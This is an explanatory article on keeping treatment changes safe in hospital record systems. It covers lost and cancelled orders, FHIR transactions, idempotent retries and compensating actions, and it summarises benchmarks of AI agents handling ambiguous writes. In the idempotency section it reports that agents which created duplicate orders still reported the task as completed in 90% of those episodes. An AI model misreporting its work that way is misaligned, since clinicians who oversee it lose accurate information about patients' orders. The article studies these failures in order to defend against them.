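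The repairs took a long time. Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for clinicians in February 2022. VA staff couldn't produce their own list of the lost orders until March 2022. That June, the head of the EHR programme told inspectors that the work was complete and that the queue held an average of 28 orders, but the inspectors had checked it that morning and found 522.

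If the apixaban order went into such a queue, the physician would see it as signed, but it would not appear in the pharmacy's system. The hospital would find out only if someone noticed the missing tablets or if software tracked whether the pharmacy had accepted the order.

### Drugs stopped in one record but active in another

Stop orders can get lost too. In the United States, a clinic's EHR sends new prescriptions to pharmacies electronically, but a decision to stop a drug may stay in the clinic's record. Unless both sides have set up CancelRx, a message type for cancelling prescriptions, someone has to phone or fax the pharmacy, or it may keep supplying the drug.

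Some prescribers worked around this by typing the stop instruction into a new prescription. *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions* (Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues, 2018) searched 1.4 million prescriptions from one week in 2016 and found 9,735 with such instructions, mostly in the notes field. About 39% changed a dose and another 39% replaced one drug with another. In these cases, the pharmacy's software could process the order for the new drug or dose, but the instruction to stop the old one was free text that a pharmacist might overlook.

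CancelRx greatly improves the agreement between the two records. UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, introduced it in October 2017. *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions* (Watterson, Stone and colleagues, 2022) covers 49,129 prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and stimulants that clinics stopped over about two years. It counts a stop as successful if the pharmacy's record showed it within 72 hours.

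Just before the launch, about 30% of stops succeeded. The success rate then jumped by an estimated 77.7 percentage points and stayed high for the following year. This estimate adjusts for the number of stops each week, so it isn't a simple difference between the two periods. The average delay had varied from less than a day to more than two days, but after the launch the pharmacies recorded the stops on the same day.

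Growing concern about opioids at the time may have contributed to the improvement but is unlikely to explain such a sudden jump. The study also covered only one organisation, which owned both the clinics and the pharmacies. It measured whether two records agreed, so it can't show whether patients stopped taking tablets they already had at home.

Watterson, Stone and colleagues (2023) interviewed staff at the same organisation for *CancelRx case study*. Before CancelRx, medical assistants received a task in the EHR whenever they needed to tell a pharmacy about a stopped drug. Most didn't phone every time, and some marked older prescriptions "Done" without calling because they assumed no refills were left. The assumption was often reasonable, but a task marked "Done" didn't show whether the pharmacy knew the drug had been stopped.

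One pharmacist described a patient whose clinic had switched her from atenolol to metoprolol, two similar heart drugs, because of a shortage. The patient didn't realise that the new drug replaced the old one and kept requesting atenolol. The pharmacy supplied both, so she may have taken a double treatment.

CancelRx solved much of this problem but created another. Pharmacists received many messages about old prescriptions and finished courses of antibiotics, and nine months after the launch, one pharmacist admitted to no longer really reading them. Software had already stopped the drug in most cases, but pharmacists still had to handle the messages that the software couldn't match to a prescription, and they could miss an important one among the rest.

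Managers considered switching CancelRx off but kept it, partly because they feared that clinics wouldn't know it was off and would assume their messages were still arriving. That would have been more dangerous than never having had the system, because staff would have stopped phoning.

Safety checks can fail when records disagree in less obvious ways. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) describes an error that attached the wrong identification codes to drugs when the VA's new EHR shared data with hospitals on the old one. Software at the old sites used those codes to check for duplicate drugs, interactions and allergies, so the checks didn't work as expected. Oracle corrected the error for new prescriptions in April 2023, but existing wrong codes remained in the shared database. The error and related faults affected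 about 250,000 patients, and the VA couldn't determine who might have come to harm.

The developers had tested whether the data arrived but not whether it was still accurate when the old sites used it. An automatic check for two anticoagulants could fail in the same way if one of the drugs had the wrong code.

### AI agents and ambiguous writes

An AI agent may also not know whether a change it sent to a record was saved. This is called an ambiguous write. Suppose an agent sends the apixaban order and the server doesn't reply in time. The server may have saved the order before the connection failed, or it may never have received it. If the agent sends the order again, the patient may end up with two apixaban orders. If it gives up after stopping the heparin, the patient may have no anticoagulant.

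*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such failures. MedToolFault runs tasks from MedAgentBench on a working record server that saves the agent's orders. The researchers introduce faults, such as a temporary server error, an outdated result, data from another patient or a timeout. Separate software then checks the agent's answer and the contents of the record.

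Researchers tested nine configurations of small open-weight models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Even on tasks that a model had completed without faults, it failed between 32.2% and 67.8% of the time when the researchers assigned a fault. The faults were deliberate, so these figures don't show how often agents would fail in a hospital. Larger commercial models may also recover better.

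Retrying an order after a timeout is dangerous because the server may already have saved it. In 60 timeout runs for each configuration, the server saved the order but returned a message that the outcome was unknown. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode created duplicates in 51 of the 60 runs with ordinary retries, and in five without that retry policy. When the server hadn't saved the order, retrying caused no duplicates, but the agent received the same message in both situations and couldn't tell from it whether the order had been saved.

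MedGuard, the researchers' remedy, is a layer of software between the agent and the record. Before the agent creates an order, MedGuard looks for equivalent orders already in the record. If it is unclear afterward whether the write succeeded, MedGuard looks again. One new matching order means the write succeeded, so MedGuard doesn't repeat it. If there is no new order, MedGuard tries the write once more. If it finds several, or can't complete the check, it leaves the outcome unresolved. MedGuard also checks the data the agent reads, for example by confirming that a result belongs to the right patient.

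With MedGuard, none of the nine configurations created a duplicate in the 60 runs. On tasks that each model could do without faults, the rate of safe success rose by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Safe success means the answer is right and the record contains the required changes and no forbidden ones.

Instructing the agent in writing to verify its work was much less effective. In a follow-up test using runs with faults, the GPT-OSS-20B agent succeeded 70.0% of the time on its own, 69.4% with a verification checklist and 92.2% with MedGuard. Two of the other three models tested also did clearly better with MedGuard than with the checklist. A hospital would therefore do better to build verification into the software than to rely on a prompt.

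MedGuard didn't make every model safer, though. Zhan and colleagues separately counted unsafe states, in which the agent made a forbidden change such as a duplicate, an unnecessary order or an order for the wrong patient. The table gives results for five models. Success rates cover all 806 runs with faults, while unsafe states were counted only in the 202 runs where the task required a change to the record.

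| Model | Safe success without MedGuard | Safe success with MedGuard | Unsafe states without MedGuard | Unsafe states with MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.2% | 75.9% | 36 | 13 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 47.5% | 75.6% | 73 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.5% | 46.0% | 67 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 13.5% | 125 | 174 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.7% | 14.1% | 22 | 71 |

Llama and Phi succeeded more often with MedGuard but also made more forbidden changes. Perhaps MedGuard helped these weak models get past errors that would otherwise have stopped them, and they then wrote the wrong thing. Weakness can't fully explain the increase, because unsafe states also rose for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, which had the largest gain in safe success.

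A low count of unsafe states can also be misleading. In a separate set of tasks, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5's unsafe states from 12 to 0, but the model's successful runs fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general one, and the agent kept repeating invalid requests without making the required change. The benchmark counts a missing order as a failure but not as an unsafe state, even though a missing apixaban order could be the most dangerous outcome for a patient whose heparin has already stopped.

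MedGuard assumes that a saved order is visible immediately and that nobody else is writing to the record, but both assumptions often fail in hospitals. When the researchers temporarily hid a saved order from the check, all four models they tested failed all 60 runs. When another program added an equivalent order at the same time, GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in 60 of 120 runs with MedGuard, compared with three without it.

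On a ward, a physician might enter the apixaban order by hand while the agent is waiting for a reply, and the agent could then mistake that order for its own. An idempotent request, which has the same effect whether the server receives it once or several times, would let the agent retry without duplicating its own order, but it wouldn't remove the physician's duplicate.

MedGuard also checks only the record. It could confirm that the apixaban order exists, but someone at the bedside would still have to check that the patient has taken the tablet and that the pump has stopped.

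## Carrying out a treatment change in stages

A change from heparin to apixaban can fail halfway because staff and software carry out its steps separately. For steps that only change the record, software can remove this risk by sending all the changes together, so that the server saves either all of them or none. Physical steps, such as stopping the heparin pump and giving the patient apixaban, can't be combined this way. The hospital has to carry them out in stages, and someone has to confirm each one before the next begins.

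### Changes that succeed or fail together

FHIR lets software send several changes to a server in one package, as either a transaction or a batch. In a transaction, HL7 requires the server to accept every change or reject them all. In a batch, the server handles each change independently, so one can succeed while another fails.

Suppose an agent sends a package that creates the apixaban order and adds an instruction to the heparin order to stop the infusion after the first tablet. If the heparin change fails, a transaction leaves the record unchanged and the patient stays on heparin. A batch could leave a new apixaban order beside a heparin order with no instruction to stop. The agent might not notice, because the server's overall reply to a batch is "200 OK", the usual success code, even when individual changes have failed. Software has to check the result of each change.

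The agent can also avoid overwriting someone else's edits by specifying which version of the heparin order it read. If a physician has edited the order since then, the server rejects the change. If the change is part of a transaction, the server rejects the whole package.

HL7 doesn't expect every server to support transactions. A server that doesn't should return an error. If an agent responded by sending the changes one at a time, the treatment could again be left only partly changed.

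CDS Hooks applies the same idea to its suggestions. The contributor lmckenzi (2018) pointed out in *Transaction behavior on suggestions* that one suggestion could create several entries that refer to each other, so the EHR would need to process them together. The concern was about links within the record, not half-finished treatment. Since version 2.0, HL7 has recommended that EHRs follow the FHIR transaction rules for all the actions in an accepted suggestion. CDS Hooks has no matching rule for system actions, so an EHR could apply only some of them.

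In the draft of version 3, HL7's *CDSHooks Response* adds a field that lets a service offer "all", "any" or "at-most-one" of the actions in a suggestion. The default is "all", chosen in the change request for the field to match current behaviour. "Any" would suit a card that lists five optional blood tests, but on a card for the heparin switch it would let a physician start the apixaban without stopping the heparin. HL7 lists 2.0.1 as the official version, so hospitals have time to decide which suggestions must be all-or-nothing.

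### Where the guarantee ends

Oracle's *FHIR Bundle transactions and batches* describes a transaction as "a single atomic database transaction", so its all-or-nothing guarantee covers one database. The pharmacy, the laboratory and the dispensing cabinet may each have their own. HL7 notes that deleting an entry normally implies nothing about the real-world thing it describes. If the pharmacy's system holds the Task for an order, the ordering system can ask to cancel it, but HL7 says there is no guarantee that the pharmacy will agree.

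A successful transaction can cause a dangerous gap in treatment. Suppose that at 14:00 the software activates the apixaban order and marks the heparin order as "stopped" in one transaction. Both changes succeed and the record is consistent, but the first apixaban tablet isn't due until 18:00. A nurse who sees the stopped order may turn off the heparin pump four hours early.

Listing the apixaban first in the package wouldn't help, because the server always processes deletions, then new entries, then updates, and the result must not depend on the sequence in which the software listed them. The orders themselves have to include the clinical timing. FHIR offers nine relationships between actions, such as "before-start" and "after-end", and one of HL7's examples schedules a second drug for an hour after the first one ends. Staff or software still have to follow the timing these fields describe.

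### A staged switch from heparin to apixaban

The hospital arranges the steps of a staged change so that the patient stays reasonably safe if any step is late. For each step, it decides what must be true beforehand, how someone will confirm the effect, and who will be told if the step stalls.

A patient can usually stay on heparin for several more hours but should have both drugs for only a few minutes. The orders and the tablet should therefore be ready while the pump is still running. The nurse then gives the tablet and immediately stops the pump, as the heparin label instructs. Giving the tablet first is also safer if the patient refuses it or can't swallow it, because the heparin is still running. If the nurse had already stopped the pump, the patient would have neither drug.

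Other changes require stopping the old drug before starting the new one. Patients who switch from an ACE inhibitor, a common blood-pressure drug, to the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan must go 36 hours without either, because the combination can cause dangerous swelling of the face and throat. Software that applied a general rule such as "never stop the old drug before starting the new one" would endanger these patients.

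The table sets out the heparin switch. The times are examples, and a hospital's own clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| Stage | What must be true first | How to confirm the effect | What the patient has if it stalls | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00: physician approves the whole switch | Recent kidney function and blood count; no bleeding or planned procedure | The signed plan lists every step | Heparin | The physician |
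| 14:05: software creates the apixaban order and the timed instruction to stop heparin, in one transaction | Nobody has changed the heparin order since the physician saw it | Software reads both entries back and compares drug, dose and time | Heparin | The physician |
| By 17:00: pharmacy supplies the tablet | A pharmacist has accepted the Task and verified the order | The tablet is on the ward | Heparin | The pharmacist, then the physician |
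| 18:00: nurse makes a final check at the bedside | The tablet is in the nurse's hand and the pump is running | The nurse confirms that there is no new bleeding and the patient can swallow | Heparin | The physician |
| Straight after: nurse gives the tablet | The nurse can stay to stop the pump | The nurse scans the tablet and sees the patient swallow it | Heparin | The physician |
| Within five minutes: nurse stops the pump | The patient has swallowed the tablet | The pump itself shows that the infusion has stopped | Both drugs | The nurse in charge, then the physician |
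| By 18:30: software closes the heparin order and cancels its clotting tests | Someone has confirmed that the pump is off | The record shows no active heparin and a second tablet due at 06:00 | Apixaban | The physician and the pharmacist |

Until the patient swallows the tablet, staff can stop at any stage and continue the heparin. If the tablet is late, the physician has to set a new time or cancel the switch. The clotting tests stay active until the switch is complete because a patient whose switch stalls still needs them.

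Once the patient has swallowed the tablet, nobody can take it back, so the safe course is then to stop the pump. The plan should therefore have no approval gate or other pause between giving the tablet and stopping the pump. The check before the tablet should cover anything that might make the physician reconsider.

Confirming a step means checking its effect, not the message that requested it. In the record, the software has to compare the saved order with what it sent, because a FHIR server isn't required to store an entry exactly as it received it. At the bedside, confirmation has to come from the pump, if it is linked to the EHR, or from someone who looks at the pump.

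### Retrying a request without repeating the order

Reading back the record is less reliable when the agent doesn't know whether its write succeeded. If it finds no apixaban order a minute after a timeout, the first request may still be on its way.

An idempotent request lets the software retry an order without duplicating it. The software attaches a unique key to the order and sends the same key with every attempt. If the server has already processed an order with that key, it returns the original result instead of creating a second order.

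Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how much such keys help. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated episodes with services such as billing, email and software deployment, and introduced faults including lost replies and delayed requests. In the standard version, only two services accepted keys, and the duplicate rate was 28%. Letting every write that could cause a duplicate accept a key was enough on its own to cut the rate to 4%, because the agents used keys in 98% of episodes once keys were available.

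The benefit depended on the fault. The table combines results from four of the models.

| What happened to the first request | Duplicates in the standard version | Duplicates when every such write accepted a key |
|---|---|---|
| The server saved it but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The server saved it but reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in flight and took effect later | 61% | 9% |
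| It reached the server twice | 74% | 7% |

Using stronger models solved only part of the problem. When a reply got lost, the six frontier models in the study created duplicates in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still in flight, they created duplicates in 56% of episodes, and GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, did so in 25%.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Suppose a request times out. It may have been lost, or it may take effect after a further delay *d*. Until the late order becomes visible, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes the task when the request is lost must resend the order within some time *T*. If *d* is longer than *T* plus any lag before saved orders appear, the agent will also resend the order when the first request is only late, and the record will contain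 two orders. The same limit applies to MedGuard, which also relies on checking the record.

Waiting longer before checking works only if the longest possible delay is known. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, an agent that waited two minutes completed the task exactly once in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an agent that waited up to an hour did so in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took about 50 simulated minutes. Agents that used keys on every write did so in 92% of episodes, in about one minute.

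A misleading check can be worse than no check. In the standard version, frontier models duplicated about 30% of the writes they could read back, but only 13% of those they could not. When they couldn't check, they usually asked a person. A software layer that was supposed to verify retries also made GPT-6 Sol less cautious. In episodes with a delayed request, the model asked for help 3% of the time with the layer and 12% without it, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71% when the layer was added.

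Reusing the original key prevented every duplicate in 432 retries of delayed requests. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the second. Software between the agent and the record should therefore create the key and attach it to every attempt. Each intended order needs its own key, even for the same drug. If a physician orders a second potassium dose after a new blood test, the server will discard that order as a repeat unless it has a new key.

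FHIR's conditional create can do a similar job. The software gives the order a unique identifier and asks the server to create it only if no entry with that identifier exists. HL7 still classes the feature as trial use, and not every server supports it. The server also has to search and save as one step. Otherwise, if two copies of a request arrive almost together, it could find no match for either and create two orders. The pharmacy's system needs the same protection, since the link between the two systems could deliver one order twice.

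Li's study used non-medical services and deliberate faults, so its percentages don't predict how often a hospital would see duplicates. But any record system that can't recognise repeated requests could create a duplicate if an agent sends a second request while the first is still being processed. People may not learn about the duplicate, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had created one.

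### When a retry is justified

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, turn these findings into a rule for a single decision. A retry is justified if at least one of these is true:

- The server guarantees that repeating the request with the same key can't have a second effect.
- In every situation that fits the evidence, the first attempt has ended without an effect and can't have one later.

A search that finds no apixaban order meets neither condition. The first request may have ended without creating an order, may still be in progress, or may have created an order that doesn't yet appear in the search. Retrying without a key creates a duplicate in the last two cases. Under the rule, such a retry is unjustified even if it creates no duplicate, because the agent could not have known which case applied.

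The experiments also show that wording can easily affect an agent's choice of key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when the instructions contained no other key. When the instructions also listed an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it used the correct one in only 10 of 40 trials. When the label was "Alternative key string", it used the correct one in 39 of 40. The larger Sol and Terra models used the correct key every time. The tests covered only four software-engineering tasks with one decision each, but they are another reason not to let the agent choose the key.

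Software can also work out which step is safe to take next. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated workflows in which some steps had finished and others had unknown outcomes. A safety layer blocked any action that might break a rule, such as starting a step before the one it depended on. Two models that were given only the evidence reached a verified finish in 9 of 58 runs. When a planning program also recommended the next action, they did so in 30.

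The planner had a complete list of the possible faults and delays, which a hospital couldn't provide. But simple rules may be enough. In a separate comparison without language models, three simpler methods finished 28 of 37 cases, as many as the full planner. Even with the planner's advice, nearly half of the 58 runs had no verified finish, so a staged plan always needs a person who can take over.

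### Earlier languages for pausing and abandoning treatment

Researchers were working on staged treatment plans in the 1990s, long before language models. They designed several languages for writing clinical guidelines that a computer could follow step by step. Two of the best known are Asbru, by Yuval Shahar, Silvia Miksch and Peter Johnson, and PROforma, by John Fox and colleagues at a cancer research charity in London.

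An Asbru plan can state the conditions for starting, suspending, resuming, aborting and completing it, along with time limits for each step. PROforma builds a guideline from plans, decisions, actions and requests for information. Its tasks can have preconditions, and its plans can have separate conditions for aborting and for finishing normally. For the heparin switch, the conditions might be:

- **Suspend** if the patient leaves the ward for a scan before taking the tablet.
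- **Resume** when the patient returns, after repeating the bedside check.
- **Abort** if the patient starts bleeding before taking the tablet, and call the physician about the heparin.
- **Complete** when the pump is off and the second tablet is on the schedule.

If a treatment switch is suspended, someone still needs to resume it, while aborting it means someone needs to decide on the patient's treatment. An agent that stops working after an error neither suspends nor aborts the switch.

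Both languages led to working software. InferMed sold a system based on PROforma, and the publisher Elsevier bought the company in 2015. Researchers used Asbru to check written guidelines for gaps and contradictions. But neither language became a standard part of hospital record systems. Translating a guideline took clinicians and programmers a lot of work, each hospital then had to connect the translation to its own data, and someone had to revise it whenever the guideline changed.

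FHIR has some of the same features, but its conditions are less detailed. HL7 Austria's *Linked Care Implementation Guide* lists three kinds of condition for an action, which cover whether it applies, when to start it and when to stop it. None is specifically for suspending or resuming an action. A FHIR order can have the status "on-hold", but the hospital has to write its own rule for when to pause it.

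A language model could reduce the work of translation by drafting the conditions from a written guideline. Clinicians would still have to check the draft, and an error in it could affect every patient on the plan. But they could review it once, before anyone used it, instead of relying on an agent to work out the conditions for each patient.

### Whether more stages mean more delay

Every stage adds a confirmation that can fail. If a hospital ran 50 multi-step changes a day with seven confirmations each, and 1% of confirmations wrongly reported a problem, staff would get three or four false alarms a day. Staff who already dismiss most drug alerts might dismiss these too. Zhu and colleagues also note that waiting to resolve one uncertain step can use up the time needed for another.

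The delay matters less when the patient is in a safe state. In the heparin switch, most of the confirmations happen in the four hours before the first tablet is due, while the heparin is running. During that time, the software can keep checking and alert someone only if a delay threatens the 18:00 dose. The only urgent alert is for a pump still running after the patient has taken the tablet.

Some safeguards also save time. In Li's tests with delays of up to two hours, the average episode took 0.9 simulated minutes when every write accepted a key, compared with 2.8 in the standard version. But a simulated clock can't measure how long nurses and pharmacists would spend on extra confirmations, so a hospital would have to measure that on its own wards.

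Many changes don't need stages. A set of routine blood tests can go into one transaction, and if one test is late, the others are still useful. Emergencies shouldn't be handled in stages either. If a patient on heparin starts bleeding heavily, the nurse should stop the pump at once and update the record afterwards.

A stage can also stall because the person alerted is busy or off duty. Before starting a switch, the hospital needs to know that a nurse, a pharmacist and a physician will be available until the pump is off. If it can't be sure of that at night, the patient can usually stay on heparin until morning.

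## Cancelling and undoing orders

Suppose a physician orders 20 millimoles of intravenous potassium over two hours and then realises that the patient doesn't need it. If the order is still an unsigned draft, the physician can withdraw it. If the order is active but the infusion hasn't started, the physician can cancel it, as long as the pharmacist and nurse hear about it in time. If the infusion is running, the nurse can discontinue it, but this doesn't remove the potassium already in the patient's blood. After the infusion has finished, staff can only compensate, which means taking a new action to offset the effect of the old one.

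People often call all four of these acts "undo", and a button with that label could trigger any of them. Staff can also mark an order as entered in error, which corrects the chart but does nothing for the patient.

| Act | State of the potassium order | FHIR status afterwards | What staff still have to deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Unsigned draft | "Cancelled", if the EHR keeps the draft | Usually nothing |
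| Cancel | Active, no dose given | "Cancelled" | A prepared bag, and anyone who hasn't heard |
| Discontinue | Active, part of the dose given | "Stopped" | The potassium already in the patient |
| Compensate | Whole dose given | "Completed", plus a new order for the compensating action | The effects of both treatments |
| Mark as entered in error | Any | "Entered-in-error" | Anything staff did because of the order |

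### Correcting the chart without hiding what happened

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) describes a rule bookkeepers followed long before computers. They never altered the books, but annotated an error and added a new entry to offset it. Hospital records need the same rule. If someone deleted a mistaken potassium order after the nurse had given half the dose, the next physician might order more without knowing about the first infusion.

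HL7 reserves "entered-in-error" for requests that should never have existed. If staff have already acted on a request, its status should be "revoked" instead. But for drug orders, the FHIR release 4 definition of "entered-in-error", reproduced in a Veterans Health Administration guide, says the pharmacy may already have dispensed the drug and the patient may have taken some of it. Software that hides every order marked as entered in error could therefore hide a real dose. Software should calculate how much potassium a patient has had from the charted doses, whatever the status of the order.

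### Why a cancellation can fail

Many hospital systems still exchange orders through HL7 version 2, which predates FHIR. Each order message carries a short code that identifies its purpose. The table shows four requests from HL7's *orderControlCodes* and the replies to them.

| Request | What the sender wants | Reply if it succeeds | Reply if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | Cancel the present action only | CR | UC, "unable to cancel" |
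| DC | Discontinue the order and all future occurrences | DR | UD, "unable to discontinue" |
| RP | Replace one or more orders with new ones | RQ | UM, "unable to replace" |
| HD | Put the order on hold | HR | UH, "unable to put on hold" |

A laboratory might reply "unable to cancel" because it has already analysed the blood, or because local rules forbid cancellation at that stage. Another reply, "request received", means only that the system will process the message later. If the EHR treated this reply as confirmation, the physician would see the infusion marked as cancelled while the pharmacy was still preparing the bag. The EHR should show "cancellation requested" until a definite answer arrives.

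"Cancel" also has different meanings in the two standards. In version 2, cancelling a daily blood test removes one test, and discontinuing it ends the series. In FHIR, "cancelled" applies to the whole drug order. If a physician cancelled a week of potassium tablets before the first one and software translated that into a version 2 "cancel", the pharmacy might drop only the first tablet.

Replacing an order carries its own risk, because the receiving system treats the replaced order as cancelled. If software sent the switch from heparin to apixaban as one "replace" message, the heparin order could end before the first apixaban tablet was due.

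### The FHIR cancellation task

HL7's *Cancelling and Modifying Requests and Tasks*, a page of its draft guide to order workflows, distinguishes withdrawing the authority for care from asking someone to stop work. The requester withdraws the authority by changing the order's status to "revoked". They don't have to check first how far the work has got, but they must notify the performer. But HL7 defines "revoked" to mean only that no further activity *should* occur, whereas "completed" means that none *will*.

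To stop one performer, the requester can change the status of that performer's Task to "cancelled", though the performer's server may refuse a change that breaks a local rule. The requester can instead send a separate Task with the code "abort" that points to the original one. The performer can accept this request and stop, or reject it and continue. HL7 has similar codes for suspending and resuming work. The draft leaves it to hospitals and more specific guides to decide when to use each method. For a running potassium infusion, calling the nurse is likely to be faster than any of these methods.

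A performer can also ask the requester to cancel an order. A pharmacist who thinks an order is dangerous rejects the Task and sends the prescriber a cancellation Task with the intent "proposal". An AI agent that finds a faulty order could do the same, so it wouldn't need permission to cancel orders itself.

HL7 also allows a requester to end an order early by marking it "completed" and recording a reason, even if staff never finished the work. That would be a poor choice for a half-delivered infusion, because anyone who missed the reason would assume the patient had received all 20 millimoles.

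A late retry can recreate a cancelled order. Suppose an agent's request times out, the physician finds the resulting order and cancels it, and the agent then sends the request again. If the request carries its original key, a server that supports keys won't create a second order. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further safeguard in TaskVM, a prototype for agents that work with mouse and keyboard. Whenever the user changes the instructions, TaskVM raises a counter and discards any action the agent was preparing under the old count, but it can't recall an action it has already sent.

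### Sagas and compensating steps

Long database transactions can delay shorter ones by holding on to parts of the database. To address this, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. The system guarantees that either every short transaction finishes or compensating transactions make up for those that did. Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?*, a vendor's glossary entry, adds that the compensating transactions run in reverse order.

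The sequence of cancellations matters when orders depend on each other. Suppose software is switching a patient from heparin to apixaban, and creates an apixaban order and then a separate order to stop the heparin at 18:00. To abandon the switch, it should cancel the stop order first. If it cancelled the apixaban first and then crashed, the heparin would still stop at 18:00 and nothing would replace it.

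Each step of a saga takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other people can see and act on a half-finished change. A nurse might give the apixaban tablet a minute before the software cancels the order.

Undoing the steps in reverse order is dangerous once the patient has swallowed the tablet. If the final step of the switch failed, a saga that followed its rule strictly would restart the heparin pump, leaving the patient on both drugs. A hospital that uses sagas therefore has to mark the step in each plan after which the software may no longer undo earlier steps.

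A compensating step can also fail. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, require a compensating transaction to finish once it has begun, because abandoning it makes no sense. Software can keep retrying a database change until it succeeds, but a hospital may be unable to complete a compensating step, for example because the ward has run out of the antidote.

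### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort the actions of AI agents into four classes:

- read-only actions, such as looking up a result, which leave nothing to undo
- reversible actions, which have an exact inverse
- compensable actions, which have no exact inverse but which a further action can make acceptable
- irreversible actions, for which no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive

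(Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" for the read-only class, not in the sense of an idempotent request.) If a user changes their mind after a compensable action, some loss is unavoidable. After an irreversible action, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that a better model can't eliminate these losses. A hospital can reduce them by putting irreversible steps as late as possible and preparing compensating actions in advance.

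Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for how far back an agent should undo its work. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, undoes that action and everything after it, and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs on tasks such as travel planning, the rule matched the quality of starting over and wasted about one-fifteenth as many steps. It would suit patient care less well, because an agent that ordered potassium by mistake and then correctly ordered an antibiotic would withdraw both orders.

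The classes are also harder to apply to treatment than to travel bookings, because a drug order changes class as staff carry it out. Five cases illustrate the difficulties.

If a physician cancels a blood test after a nurse has drawn the blood, the laboratory can discard the sample, but the draw itself is irreversible. Even so, the patient has usually lost only a few millilitres of blood. A hospital that required the strictest approval gate for every irreversible action would waste much of its effort on cases like this.

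Suppose a nurse stops a 20-millimole potassium infusion after an hour, when 10 millimoles have gone in. The rest is easy to cancel. If the patient's potassium level is now too high, a physician can order calcium to protect the heart, or insulin with glucose to move potassium into the cells for a few hours. Insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, so this treatment needs its own blood tests. The chart must also show that the patient received 10 millimoles, because recording zero or 20 could lead to the wrong next dose.

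If a patient has already been given midazolam, a common sedative, flumazenil can block its effect. But flumazenil can wear off first, so a patient who wakes up may become drowsy again and stop breathing properly. It can also cause seizures in people who regularly take drugs of the same type as midazolam. Other sedatives, such as propofol, have no antidote, so staff have to support the patient's breathing until the drug wears off.

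Abruptly cancelling a beta-blocker can itself cause harm. Beta-blockers slow the heart, and a patient with heart disease who suddenly stops taking one can develop chest pain or have a heart attack, so physicians usually reduce the dose gradually. In the EHR, restarting the drug appears to undo the cancellation. But after three days without it, the patient's heart rate and blood pressure may have changed, and restarting the drug can't reverse a heart attack.

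Correcting a test result doesn't cancel an order that another doctor has already based on it. For example, a second doctor may start a potassium infusion because the laboratory reported a low potassium level of 2.9 mmol/L. If the laboratory then discovers that the blood came from someone else and corrects the result, the infusion still continues.

Korth and colleagues analysed this kind of problem with an airline example. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them booked, and the airline has refused 10 requests. One customer books the last five seats, a second asks for three and is refused, and the first then cancels. The flight is back to 95 bookings, but there are now 11 refusals. If the first customer had never booked, the second would have got the three seats, leaving 98 bookings and 10 refusals.

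Korth and colleagues call a compensation sound if

X(S) = Y(S)

where *S* is the starting state, *X* is everything that happened, including the original action and its compensation, and *Y* is what the other parties would have done on their own. The airline's cancellation is acceptable but not sound. For the patient, *Y* is a day on which the second doctor saw the right result and ordered nothing. Correcting the result alone doesn't achieve this, so someone also has to find that doctor and stop the infusion.

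Software could list everyone who opened a result before the laboratory withdrew it. Gray describes an early proposal to track every transaction that depended on a wrong value, but the dependency information turned out to grow exponentially. A hospital could track only the first step, from the result to the people who opened it, though the list would miss a doctor who heard the result by phone.

### How well agents recover after faults

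*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) tests how agents cope when a change goes wrong. Its 36 workflows cover eight areas of business software, such as payments, databases and messaging, but none is medical. The results come from 12 workflows that the researchers held back for testing.

Each trial is a pair of runs with the same random seed, one with a fault and one without. The main recovery score counts only pairs in which the agent succeeded without the fault, so an agent's inability to do the task doesn't lower the score.

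The main study tested a fault in which the service saved the agent's change but the reply was lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of 2,880 fault-free runs, but when the fault occurred, they recovered in only 46.7% of those cases. With simple retries, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate.

Newer commercial models did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 together completed 79.2% of runs without faults but recovered in 21.5% of cases with simple retries. Adding idempotency keys raised recovery to only 33.2%, because just three of the 12 workflows used services that recognised them. When Sah and colleagues made every service recognise the keys, recovery rose to 97.2% with no duplicates.

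The timing of the fault mattered as much as the method. The table gives the two commercial models' recovery rates on four workflows that could leave a change half done.

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault partway through | Change saved, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with keys | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Agent's own log of changes | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
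| Check before retrying | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

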